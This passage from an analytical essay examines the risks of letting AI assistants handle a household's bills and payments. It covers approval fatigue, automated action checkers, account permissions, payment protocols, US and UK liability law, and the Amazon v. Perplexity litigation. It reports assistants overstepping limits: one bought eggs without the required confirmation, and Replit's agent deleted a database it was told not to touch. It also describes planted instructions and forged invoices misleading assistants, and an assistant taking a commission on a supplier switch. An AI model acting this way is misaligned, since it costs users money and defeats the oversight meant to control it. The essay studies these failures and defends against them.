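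Human inspections have a version of this problem. A payee who knows that a reviewer is coming can tidy the house and fill in missing receipts, but he cannot change what the bank recorded last year. A laboratory test of a model has no earlier records to check, because all the evidence comes from the test itself. Records of real use are therefore better evidence. To learn how an assistant handles household bills, an inspector could, with the users' permission, compare a random sample of past payments with what the users had asked for. The sample would still miss rare failures, and checking it would cost more than running a test.

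### People who press "approve"

The usual safeguard against assistants overstepping, following planted instructions or misreporting their work is to have a person approve each important step. The best evidence on how well this works comes from Claude Code, which used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of these requests. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully they checked, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% if only 3% were bad. To test whether people notice errors, researchers have to insert some deliberately.

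Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous permission request, using 1,053 professional testers hired through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among those who met it early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

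Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. The decline fits that explanation, but the people who reached 50 requests may have included more who clicked quickly from the start.

Ruth might be better or worse than the testers at catching a bad request. The testers were in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, while Ruth would presumably look harder at a request to send $480 of her savings. She could also understand "pay $480 to the gas company" more easily than most people can understand a computer command. But the planted command was clearly dangerous, whereas a fraudulent payment may differ from a real one only in the account number. The testers were also professionals, and a person who had trouble with figures after a stroke might approve more errors than they did, or might take longer over each request and approve fewer.

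The frequency of requests also matters. If Ruth has ten bills a month, she will not see her fiftieth request until the fifth month, and the fatigue of a long working session may never set in. An assistant that asked before sending every email could reach fifty requests in a week.

In a study of millions of interactions that Anthropic published in February 2026, people let Claude Code run without any manual approval more often as they gained experience with it. They did so in about 20% of sessions when they had fewer than 50 sessions of experience, and in over 40% by 750 sessions, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, attributes the increase to a gradual build-up of trust. It adds that Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some users may have been changing a setting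 they had never liked.

By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the software to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Many of these users understand computers well. If they turn off a safeguard because it interrupts them, ordinary users seem unlikely to put up with it for long.

Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users kept supervising the assistant, but approved fewer single steps and interrupted more often when something looked wrong. This may be a better use of attention for a programmer watching a long task. It would work poorly for payments, which can go through in seconds, before the user can interrupt. A bank could give users time to do so by holding an assistant's larger payments for a day.

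People also seem to pay more attention to a plan than to a single step. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the assistant's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must have been matters of taste rather than errors caught. Still, Ruth might check one list of next month's payments more carefully than ten separate requests, and be more likely to notice that the gas bill was missing.

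Since August 2026, Anthropic has been replacing most approval requests with auto mode, in which a separate program checks each action. The program blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers were given. The testers refused only 6 that the program allowed, so using both would have blocked 943, about half a percentage point more, and missed the other 110.

Other tests also favoured the program, though less clearly. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own settings, and another model graded the harm, so some of the gap may have other causes. The program missed 12% of the artificial examples that Apollo Research used to attack it, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened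 it. Anthropic sells the product and designed most of these comparisons, but that alone is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 89% against 13.6%.

The program checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. A household version would also need information about what is normal for the household. Without that information about Ruth's family, a checker would have to block every large gift or allow every one. Too many false alarms would bring back the interruptions users wanted to escape. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included at least one blocked action.

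If the program blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the assistant cannot make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The user therefore has to judge the most suspicious sessions, possibly late in a long day. For a bank account, it would be safer to stop the assistant at that point and contact someone Ruth had named in advance.

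## AI assistants in use: account permissions, payment rules and disputes

In September 2026, Meta released an AI assistant called Muse in the United States. It reads email, fills in forms, shops and negotiates, and most of it is free. Meta designed it for people with no technical experience, so Ruth could set it up in an evening. How much harm it could do would depend largely on the permissions she gave it. If it lost her money, who bore the loss would depend largely on a payments law that Congress passed in 1978.

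### Getting into the account

Muse works on a virtual machine, a sealed-off computer in the cloud that also holds the user's data. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the user chooses which services to connect and how much access to give. For email, she can let Muse read messages, or read and send them. Any password she shares is stored where Muse can use it without seeing it. A planted message therefore can't trick Muse into repeating the password.

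A second program, Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* reports that Sentinel separates read access from write access, sets time limits on permissions, lets low-risk tasks through and stops for confirmation before anything consequential. It does much the same job as the checking program in Claude Code. Meta's announcement gives no figures on how often Sentinel is wrong.

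Perplexity, an AI search company, gives its assistant access to users' accounts through its web browser, Comet. According to Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*, Comet runs on the user's computer and stores her logins there, and the assistant uses them to buy things. When the assistant uses a saved login, no token scope limits what it can do in the shop.

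Providers commonly tell their assistants to ask before buying something, but the assistant has to recognise when it is about to make a purchase. In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery, without requesting confirmation as OpenAI had designed it to do. That July, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur who had told it to change nothing. In both cases the limit existed only as an instruction to the model, and the account accepted whatever the model did. Two well-publicised cases cannot establish how common such failures are, but they do show why a limit in the account itself is worth having.

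### One grant from start to finish

Suppose Ruth wants Muse to answer her insurer's questions about her broken ankle, and to buy her a walking stick for no more than $40.

Ruth connects her email first. She wants Muse to reply to the insurer, so she chooses "read and send". Muse can now read her whole mailbox, including letters from her doctor and her bank. Email companies' permissions tend to be just as broad. Google lets Gmail users allow outside software to read or send their mail, but doesn't let them limit reading to mail from one sender. Mailboxes also receive password-reset links and one-time codes, so software that can read Ruth's email may be able to get into her other accounts.

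When the insurer writes, Muse drafts a reply and asks Ruth to approve it before sending. If she reads the draft, her approval narrows her broad permission to one message at a time. Muse does not ask her each time it opens a message.

Muse finds a walking stick and shows Ruth the total, say $38. If she approves, Muse pays through Link, a payment service run by Stripe. At the more than one million businesses that accept Link directly, Muse uses Ruth's saved payment method. For other shops, Link issues a single-use card number limited to the approved purchase, so a dishonest shop that kept the number could not charge it again. The single-use number is the tightest limit in the arrangement because it works even if the model misbehaves. But a card payment normally carries the shop's name and the amount, with no description of the goods, so this limit would not stop Muse from buying a $38 umbrella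 from the same shop instead.

| What Ruth intends | Closest setting | What the setting also allows |
|---|---|---|
| Muse reads the insurer's messages | Read email | Reading every other message, including password-reset links |
| Muse answers questions about her ankle | Send email, with confirmation | Any message she approves without reading it properly |
| Muse buys a walking stick for up to $40 | Approval of the total, then a single-use card | Other goods from the same shop at the same price |
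| Muse stops when the claim is settled | Disconnect the mailbox by hand | Continued reading until she remembers |

Muse shows Ruth an audit trail of everything it has done and plans to do. Tom's accounting would not include plans, because an accounting covers only the past. The trail is Muse's report on its own actions, so it needs checking against Ruth's card statement.

If she disconnects the mailbox, Muse can no longer read it, but it keeps what it has learned unless she tells it to forget particular things. Meta promises not to share her conversations with its advertising systems, but it may use her interactions to train its models unless she opts out. Tom, by contrast, would legally need Ruth's informed consent before using her letters for his own purposes.

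### Signed instructions and special cards

A shop that receives an order from Ruth's assistant can't see what she told the assistant. Several payment companies are trying to send proof of the customer's approval along with the payment.

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025, and more than 60 institutions have joined, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to the website State of AI. The launch version uses digitally signed records called mandates. If Ruth is present for the purchase, the shop signs a list of the goods and the price, and she signs the same list on her phone. The shop can check her signature before it ships anything. If she wants the assistant to buy while she is asleep, she signs conditions in advance, such as a walking stick under $40 by Friday, and the assistant buys the item when it finds a match. The card network and her bank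 receive another record showing that an AI assistant took part and whether she was present.

These mandates put into practice much of what South and colleagues proposed for delegation tokens, and they would settle some disputes quickly. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from a trade group for retail banks, gives the hypothetical example of an assistant that buys 500 apples when the user wanted 5. If Ruth signed a list with 5 apples on it, the shop made the mistake. If the list said 500, she approved the purchase, even if she didn't check it carefully. Conditions signed in advance leave more room for dispute, since "apples for the week" might arguably cover 500, although "no more than $10 of apples" would not.

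Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, the assistant attaches a digital signature to its requests, and the shop checks it against a register of approved assistants to tell a customer's assistant from an anonymous bot. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a substitute tied to one assistant, so Ruth could cancel the substitute and keep her card. Shaping Tomorrow's *Know Your Agent* (2026) reports that Mastercard made its first such payment in Hong Kong with the bank HSBC and has extended the scheme to the United States, Australia and India. It also reports that Visa handled more than 106 million disputes worldwide in 2025, 35% more than in 2019. With so many disputes, evidence that a computer can check is very useful to banks.

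A signature shows that Ruth approved the purchase, but not that she understood it. Artzt and deVadoss argue in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that human oversight is meaningful only if the person has the information, authority and time to stop an action before it does harm. They are writing about organisations, but the test also suits a household. A signed list gives Ruth the information, but she may not have time to consider a request that arrives while she is cooking.

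### Who pays when a payment goes wrong

In the United States, Regulation E, which implements the 1978 Electronic Fund Transfer Act, caps what a consumer can lose to unauthorized debit card transactions and electronic bank transfers. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, she can lose at most $50 if she reports the transfer within two days of discovering it and $500 if she reports it within 60 days. After that there is no cap. The bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorized. It also cannot hold her liable for any unauthorized transfer unless it first gave her certain disclosures (eCFR, *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*).

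These protections depend on whether a transfer was unauthorized. Under the wording reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, a transfer is unauthorized only if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. There is a large exception. If the consumer gave someone her card, code or other means of access, that person's transfers do not count as unauthorized until she tells the bank that he may no longer make them.

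Suppose Ruth lends Tom her debit card to buy $50 of groceries, and he also withdraws $400 for himself. He has no actual authority to take the $400, but Regulation E gives her no claim against the bank, because she handed him the card. If she phoned Tom and demanded the card back, his authority would end under agency law, but Regulation E would not protect her from his next withdrawal unless she had told the bank that he was no longer authorized.

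The regulation does not mention AI assistants. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines a person as a human being or an organisation, which leaves out software. If an assistant with Ruth's bank login pays $400 instead of $40, one could say that she made the payment herself with a faulty tool, or that the provider made it with access she had supplied. On either reading the transfer is not unauthorized, and she has no claim on the bank. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* likewise states that if a consumer supplies her credentials, the law presumes a payment is authorized even when it goes beyond what she intended.

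Some lawyers for banks are less confident. Lande (2026) warns in *New Reg E Liability* that AI purchases could dramatically increase what banks owe. A court might reach that result by treating the assistant as an outsider without authority, then refusing to apply the exception because Ruth gave her login to software rather than a person. That reading seems strained, since an unauthorized transfer also has to come from a person.

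Ruth's position is stronger if a stranger plants an instruction that makes the assistant send him $400. A person without authority then caused the transfer, and she never gave him access to her account. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that the exception does not cover someone who obtained the means of access by fraud or robbery. The bank could reply that the stranger never had her login and only fooled her software, much as a fraudster might persuade her to send the money herself, in which case she would usually bear the loss. I think Ruth has the better argument on the wording alone, because she did not decide to pay him, but the Association treats the question as open.

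Disconnecting an assistant in the provider's app may not count as telling the bank. If Ruth cancels the assistant's access token on the bank's page, the bank knows she has withdrawn access. If the assistant was using her saved password, she should change the password and phone the bank.

The company that supplies the payment credential may also have duties to Ruth. Under the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a company is a financial institution if it issues a means of access and agrees to provide electronic transfers. A digital wallet company that issues cards for assistants might therefore have some of a bank's duties, but a provider whose software only types Ruth's password into her bank's website probably would not.

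Credit cards come under a separate rule, Regulation Z, which caps a cardholder's loss from unauthorized use at $50. The cap does not apply if whoever used the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". According to Mondaq, this exception arguably covers an assistant that exceeds its instructions. But the cardholder can still dispute a purchase if she did not accept the goods or the shop did not deliver them as agreed, which makes a credit card the safer choice for an assistant's shopping.

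The card networks go further than the law by promising that cardholders will pay nothing for unauthorized transactions. The Consumer Bankers Association worries that assistants will bypass the card networks for cheaper payment systems, such as stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the value of a currency). An assistant looking for the lowest price might save Ruth a dollar that way but leave her without the right to dispute the purchase.

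Chargeflow, a company that helps shops handle payment disputes, found no rule or guidance from the Bureau on AI assistants as of November 2026. The Association would prefer private rules that bind providers, shops and banks. Its members have an interest in avoiding new legal liability, but private rules did give cardholders much of their current protection.

### Orders that nobody reviewed

Ruth might try to cancel the order for 500 apples, arguing that she never saw it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act makes that difficult. Under the Act, two "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step, can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of" what they did. The Act dates from 1999, long before language models, but the wording fits an assistant ordering from a shop's website.

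The Act lets an individual undo some mistakes she makes when dealing with the other side's software. She can do this only if the software gave her no chance to correct the mistake, and if she reports it promptly, follows reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and has not benefited from them. This rule helps a shopper who types 500 instead of 5, but it is poorly suited to mistakes made by her own assistant.

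Disclosures raise a similar difficulty. Many laws require a lender to give the borrower certain information, and it is unclear whether giving it to her assistant is enough. At a 2025 Consumer Bankers Association symposium, some participants thought software might read dense documents better than people do, while others feared that consumers would never see the documents. After her mild stroke, Ruth might well learn more from a good summary than from thirty pages of loan terms, but she should still receive the full terms so that somebody else can check the summary.

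Her other option is to claim against the provider. The symposium's participants doubted that many people would do this over small losses, because legal costs are high and most online services use arbitration clauses that prevent customers from suing as a group. Terms of service can also limit the provider's liability. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024, for example, capped it at $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous year, whichever was more. For someone who had paid $20 a month all year, the cap was $240.

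Link covers Muse users for damaged or lost items, price drops and returns on eligible purchases. Ruth could get her money back for a walking stick that arrived broken, but none of these protections would replace money that went to a fraudster.

A company can less easily deny responsibility for software that communicates with customers on its behalf. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), the airline's chatbot had told a bereaved customer that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling, which contradicted another page on the airline's website. The airline called the chatbot a separate legal entity, but the British Columbia tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. It awarded him about C$650 in damages. Ruth could cite the case if a shop's chatbot misled her about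 refunds, but it would not settle who pays when her own assistant misreads the shop's refund policy.

### The British and European position

Under Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it. The bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment, less up to £35, unless the customer acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent with her security details. The regulations have no direct counterpart to the American exception for people the customer gave access to. A British customer could therefore argue that she consented to a payment of £40 but not one of £400. Her bank might answer that giving software her password was grossly negligent, but this would be harder to argue if the software used a token the bank had issued.

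The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British payment companies, said in March 2026 that it was considering whether payments by AI assistants need new rules, according to Shaping Tomorrow. Chargeflow reports that the Treasury has also consulted on the subject. It says the European Union's AI Act does not list shopping assistants as high-risk systems, so the Act's strictest requirements do not apply to them, but its rules on disclosing the use of AI already do.

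### Amazon v. Perplexity

All these rules assume that the shop accepts the order. Amazon has spent more than a year trying to keep other companies' assistants out of its store. In October 2025 its lawyer accused Perplexity of persistently refusing to operate openly and of covertly sending Comet's assistant into the store (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon then sued, alleging that Perplexity had disguised the assistant's visits as ordinary use of Google's Chrome browser.

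Perplexity replied that Amazon was blocking its own customers to protect its advertising. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* quotes Perplexity's argument that AI assistants "don't have eyeballs" for advertisements and that nobody can talk them into buying extras. There is some support for this view. "Sponsored" labels made the models in the shopping experiments less likely to choose a product, and Amazon had released its own AI shopping feature eight days before it sent the letter. Amazon's complaint about disguise could still be fair even if it also had a commercial motive.

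The case depended on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law. It lets a computer's owner sue anyone who intentionally accesses it without authorization, obtains information and causes at least $5,000 of loss within a year. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered users' Amazon accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, according to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. On that view, Ruth's consent alone does not authorize an assistant to enter her account.

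Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that Judge Chesney relied on Facebook v. Power Ventures. In that case, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held Power Ventures liable because it kept using Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though the account owners had given permission. Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data it had collected. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order while it considered an appeal.

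On August 4, 2026, it threw the order out. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes the question as one of first impression, meaning that no earlier decision had settled it. The judges looked closely at how Comet works, as Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, recounts:

1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
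2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions, such as where to click next.
4. The browser carries out the instructions on the user's computer.

On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The court held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions does not count as entering Amazon's computers. The assistant could not have entered them either, because it is "a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*), so the user was the one who entered them. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for using an assistant.

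The reasoning matches the Restatement's view of programs as instruments of the people who use them. It protects Ruth's choice of assistant, but if she is the one who enters Amazon's store, she may also be liable for what happens there. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. A bank could use the same reasoning to argue that Ruth, not her assistant, made the mistaken $400 payment. The court tried to limit this reasoning by saying that it was not deciding whether Perplexity could avoid liability in other contexts, such as a negligence claim.

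The decision also did not give Perplexity a right to enter the store. Zhang and Xu ask who should control such access, and the court decided only that one hacking law did not settle that question in Amazon's favour. In a footnote, the court preserved Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service. On September 10 the court rejected Amazon's attempt to undo the ruling (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

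Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, accusing Perplexity of making a claim to the Ninth Circuit that was inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The accusation could matter a good deal if Amazon can prove it, because the August ruling depended on the facts the judges had.

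The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Muse. Users who sent it to shop there saw a message that an unauthorized AI agent was violating the customer terms they had accepted. Meta had refused a request to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to capture customers' login details. Meta had said in its launch announcement that Muse cannot see passwords but that the user's virtual machine stores them, so the two companies may be describing the same design.

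The August ruling may protect Muse less than it protects Comet. Comet's browser runs on the shopper's own computer, while Muse's runs on a machine that Meta provides in the cloud. Amazon could therefore argue that Meta itself is accessing the store. Meta could answer that the machine is dedicated to one user and acts on that user's instructions. The Ninth Circuit did not have to consider that arrangement.

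Amazon compares assistants to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is weak in one respect, because Ruth already has an Amazon account and could place the same order by hand. Amazon's demand that assistants identify themselves is much easier to defend. A shop that knows it is dealing with software can watch for fraud and keep better records for a dispute. But an assistant that identifies itself is also easier to block, so providers have little reason to be open unless the shop has to accept their assistants. A bank needs a good reason to refuse a notarised power of attorney, but Amazon is under no such obligation, so Ruth will have to order the walking stick herself or buy it somewhere else.

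## Three faults traced through each arrangement

The following case is invented. Ruth has full capacity and receives $3,200 a month, all of it from Social Security. For the past year an AI assistant with her bank login and access to her email has paid her rent ($1,500), utilities and groceries. Her account holds $9,000 just after January's payment arrives, and she reads her bank statement at the end of each month. In January three things go wrong:

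- **January 5:** the assistant moves her electricity contract to a supplier that charges $20 a month more and pays the provider a commission.
- **January 12:** it pays a false invoice for $480, which a fraudster has made to look like a bill from her gas company with a new account number.
- **January 27:** a $96 yearly renewal of her grocery delivery membership goes through, although Ruth disconnected the assistant in the provider's app on January 20.

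Tom could instead have done this work as her agent under a limited power of attorney, or her daughter could have helped as her supporter under a Texas agreement. Tom could also have been her representative payee, but only if the Social Security Administration had found her unable to manage her benefits.

### The commission

As a payee, Tom would have had no authority to switch the contract, because payees may not sign legal documents, other than Social Security's own, for a beneficiary. If he had switched it anyway, probably nobody would have noticed. His yearly report would show money spent on utilities, which is a proper use of benefits. The agency would be unlikely to treat the extra $240 a year as misuse, because it paid for Ruth's electricity, and Ruth would therefore bear the cost.

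Under a power of attorney, Tom's authority depends on the wording. If Ruth had authorized him to pay four named companies, he would have had no authority to replace one of them. But if she had granted general authority over a subject listed in the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, section 203 would have let him make contracts for that purpose "on terms agreeable to the agent" and cancel existing ones. He would still have breached his duty of loyalty, because the Act allows some conflicts of interest, but hardly one that makes Ruth pay more for the same electricity. Tom would owe her the difference, but she might not find out. She can demand records of what he received and spent on her behalf, and those might not include a payment to Tom himself.

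Ruth's daughter would have had to show her the contract, so Ruth would at least have seen the price before signing. A Texas supporter is not allowed to profit from the role, but a daughter who kept quiet about a commission would be as hard to catch as Tom.

With the assistant, the provider knows about the commission from the first day and may be the only party that does. Ruth's bank has no reason to object. Ruth might notice a higher bill in February, but she could easily blame an extra $20 on the weather.

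Any claim would be against the provider. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, by the law firm Goodwin, describes this area of law as unsettled when software fills a gap in its instructions. In its example, an assistant books a connecting flight that meets every condition the user set but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. Ruth's position is a little better than that traveller's, because she asked the assistant to pay for electricity and never asked it to choose a supplier. But the provider's terms might permit commissions.

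Consumer Reports' *The Consumer Finance AI Standard* proposes that a financial product's main objective should be the customer's interest, ahead of the company's revenue or a partner's margins. A provider that took this commission would fail that standard, but it is not law and would not get Ruth her $240 back.

### The false invoice

None of the older arrangements reliably stops a good forgery. Tom might have spotted the new account number and phoned the gas company, or he might have paid. A limit of $500 a bill in his power of attorney would not have helped, but a list of approved account numbers would have if he had checked it. Ruth's daughter would have read the invoice with her, so two people would have had a chance to notice the new number.

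Whichever of them was helping, the fraud would probably be discovered when somebody read the January statement 19 days later, or when the real gas company asked about its unpaid bill. Ruth would usually bear the loss. The agency covers some losses from misuse, but a payee who fell for a forgery has probably not misused anything. A Texas supporter has no duty of ordinary care, but an agent under a power of attorney does unless the document removes it. As her agent, Tom would have to repay the $480 if he had been careless, but Ruth would have no claim against him if he had been careful.

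The assistant might have asked Ruth to confirm the payment, and she might have agreed because the request named her gas company. The outcome of her dispute with the bank would then depend on whether the payment was unauthorized. If it was, and she reported it promptly after reading the statement, she would lose at most $50 and perhaps nothing. If it was authorized, she would lose $480.

The bank could rely on the exception for people to whom a customer has given access, although the official examples in the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* are family members and co-workers, not software. Even if the exception does not apply to an assistant, Ruth's case is weak because she asked the assistant to pay her bills, and software that pays a forged bill is much like a customer who is tricked into paying one.

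*AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) reports that Citi, PNC and Citizens now have terms that hold customers liable for what AI assistants do with their accounts. *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers.

Benton (2025) explains in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* that such terms cannot make a customer liable for more than Regulation E allows. The bank also cannot increase her liability because she was careless, even if she wrote her PIN on her card. If a court found that the $480 payment was unauthorized, Ruth would be protected whatever she had agreed to. The terms could still do harm by discouraging customers from complaining.

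The bank may also lack evidence. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what an assistant spent without seeing what the shopper authorized. For card payments, Visa requires providers to register, verify the user's instructions and keep records, according to Goodwin. In *The next generation of commerce*, American Express promises that it will in future protect eligible customers from charges related to an assistant's errors, if the assistant is registered and has sent the company the customer's authenticated instructions. It isn't clear whether falling for a forgery would count as such an error, and a fraudster would probably ask for a bank transfer rather than a card payment anyway.

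### The renewal

The $96 charge could have happened in two ways that would look much the same on Ruth's statement. The assistant may have paid it because a task Ruth had started was still running, or the delivery company may have charged her account directly, under a recurring authorization that the assistant set up a year ago.

If the company made the charge, disconnecting the assistant could not have stopped it, because the assistant was no longer involved. Under the rule in the eCFR, Ruth can stop a recurring transfer by telling her bank at least three business days before it is due, so a phone call on January 20 would have been early enough. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.10 Preauthorized Transfers* adds that once a bank knows a customer has withdrawn her authorization, it must block all future payments of that debit and may not wait for the company to stop requesting them. The bank can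 ask her to confirm in writing within 14 days that she has told the company.

Ruth could make that call only if she knew about the renewal. The company must give her a copy of the authorization, but the copy may have gone to a mailbox that only the assistant reads. She could also argue that she never agreed to the renewal, because under the same commentary only the consumer can authorize recurring transfers, and a merchant cannot do it for her. The company would answer that the assistant was her tool, so she did agree. The commentary does not cover software, and either side could win.

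If the assistant made the payment, Ruth has a better claim against the provider than she had over the electricity, because the assistant acted after she had withdrawn permission. Goodwin advises providers to make a withdrawal take effect before the next transaction. But few people would sue over $96. The bank could say it had not heard from her. If she had phoned the bank, her notice would have counted even if it never reached a particular employee. Customers are worse off under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, which lets a bank argue that the employee handling the transaction did not know about the withdrawal.

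Revocation would have worked differently with people. If Tom had been Ruth's agent, he would have lost his authority when she told him to stop, and he would have owed her $96 if he renewed the membership anyway. The renewal would still have bound her if the delivery company acted in good faith and did not know she had revoked his authority. If Tom had been her payee, she could have removed him only by persuading the agency. Her daughter never had authority to pay, so ending the support agreement would not have cancelled any renewal Ruth had arranged.

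### The most Ruth can lose

These faults cost Ruth less than $600 at first, but a fraudster who finds that an assistant pays false invoices will send more of them. A simple bound shows how much she could lose before anyone stopped it:

loss ≤ the smaller of *B* and *c* × *d*

Here *B* is the money in the account, including deposits that arrive while the assistant still has access. The daily cap, *c*, is the most the assistant can send in a day, and *d* is the number of days until somebody notices the fault and access ends.

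Suppose the bank lets the assistant send $50 a day. If Ruth catches the problem on her next monthly statement, *d* is at most 31 and she can lose up to $1,550. If the only check is a yearly accounting, *d* could be 366 and she could lose up to $18,300. The account would have had $47,400 available by then, so the daily cap limits the loss rather than the balance.

An assistant can also keep sending money after somebody complains, until its access ends. Investigations of agents in England and Wales take an average of 198 working days, or about 277 calendar days. An assistant that kept its access that long could send another $13,850.

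Without a cap, only the balance limits the loss. The assistant could send all $9,000 within minutes on the first evening, weeks before the January statement, and no realistic review schedule could prevent that. Tom could also empty the account in a morning if he had full access, but he would have to decide to steal and risk prison, whereas one planted message could mislead an assistant into doing it.

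A cap of $50 a day would also block the rent. The bank would need a list of regular payees, such as the landlord and the gas company, each with its own account number and maximum. It would apply the cap to everyone else. This would block payment of the $480 invoice, although the fraudster could ask for ten daily payments of $48. If Ruth alone could add companies to the list, the $50 cap would apply to a new electricity supplier until she approved it, and the bank would block any larger bill.

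Ruth's groceries cost much less than $50 a day, so a monthly limit might suit her better.

| Limit on payments to anyone not on the list | Most she can lose in 31 days | Most she can lose in 366 days |
|---|---|---|
| $50 a day | $1,550 | $18,300 |
| $500 a calendar month | $1,000 | $6,500 |
| None | $9,000 | $47,400 |

The monthly figures allow for the worst timing, since 31 days can fall in two calendar months and 366 days in thirteen. The $47,400 is unlikely because the landlord would complain as soon as the rent didn't arrive.

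The balance is no longer a limit if the account has an overdraft or the assistant can borrow in Ruth's name. In a Consumer Reports survey of more than 4,000 American adults, about a third were comfortable with software moving money between their own accounts to avoid a fee, but only 15% were comfortable with software applying for credit. Their greater caution about credit makes sense, because borrowing can cost them money they do not yet have.

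### If Ruth develops dementia

If Ruth develops dementia while the assistant is still connected, the software carries on as before and keeps paying her bills. This can hide her decline from relatives, who might otherwise first realise that something is wrong when they find unpaid bills.

Her approval no longer protects her, because she can press the button without being able to judge the request. The provider's records will look the same as if she had checked carefully. To revoke the assistant's access, she would have to remember that it exists, suspect a problem and find the right setting. She might also panic and disconnect it when it was working well, and then the rent would go unpaid.

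If nobody else reads Ruth's statements, *d* has no obvious limit. Two years of unnoticed payments at $50 a day come to $36,500. She would also miss the deadlines for reporting unauthorized payments. The eCFR text requires a bank to extend them to a reasonable period if extenuating circumstances caused the delay. Benton gives the official examples, which are hospitalization and extended travel. Dementia seems at least as good an excuse, but unlike travel it does not end, so it is hard to say how long the extension should last. Ruth's daughter could report the payments for her, though the bank may want documents showing that she is acting on Ruth's behalf.

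The effect on the assistant's permission is uncertain. If the assistant is only Ruth's tool, its payments are her own acts, and someone acting for her might be able to undo some of the resulting contracts because she lacked capacity. If a court treated the provider as her agent, the provider's authority would ordinarily end once it knew that her incapacity was permanent. The assistant may have read a letter from her memory clinic, but it is doubtful that the law would treat the provider as knowing everything its software has read.

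A lawyer could also argue that the authority survives. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act defines a power of attorney as a record that grants an agent authority to act in the principal's place, "whether or not the term power of attorney is used". The principal can sign electronically, and the power is durable by default. The provider, as a company, can be an agent, so Ruth might have created a durable power when she pressed "connect". The provider would then owe her duties that no terms of service could remove. This argument probably goes too far, because the drafters' comments limit the definition to grants that appear to be powers of attorney, and a settings screen does not look like one.

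The Act's definition of incapacity is more helpful to users. An impairment counts only if the person cannot handle information or decisions "even with the use of technological assistance". If an assistant explained Ruth's bills well enough for her to decide what to pay, she might still have capacity to manage them. Software that paid the bills without explaining them would not help her meet that test.

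Somebody else eventually has to take over. If the Social Security Administration appointed a payee, Ruth's benefits would go into a new account that the assistant could not reach, but her existing savings would remain exposed. An agent with a durable power over her banking could tell the bank to cut off the assistant. A supporter could only help Ruth tell the bank herself.

### Whether Tom may run the assistant for her

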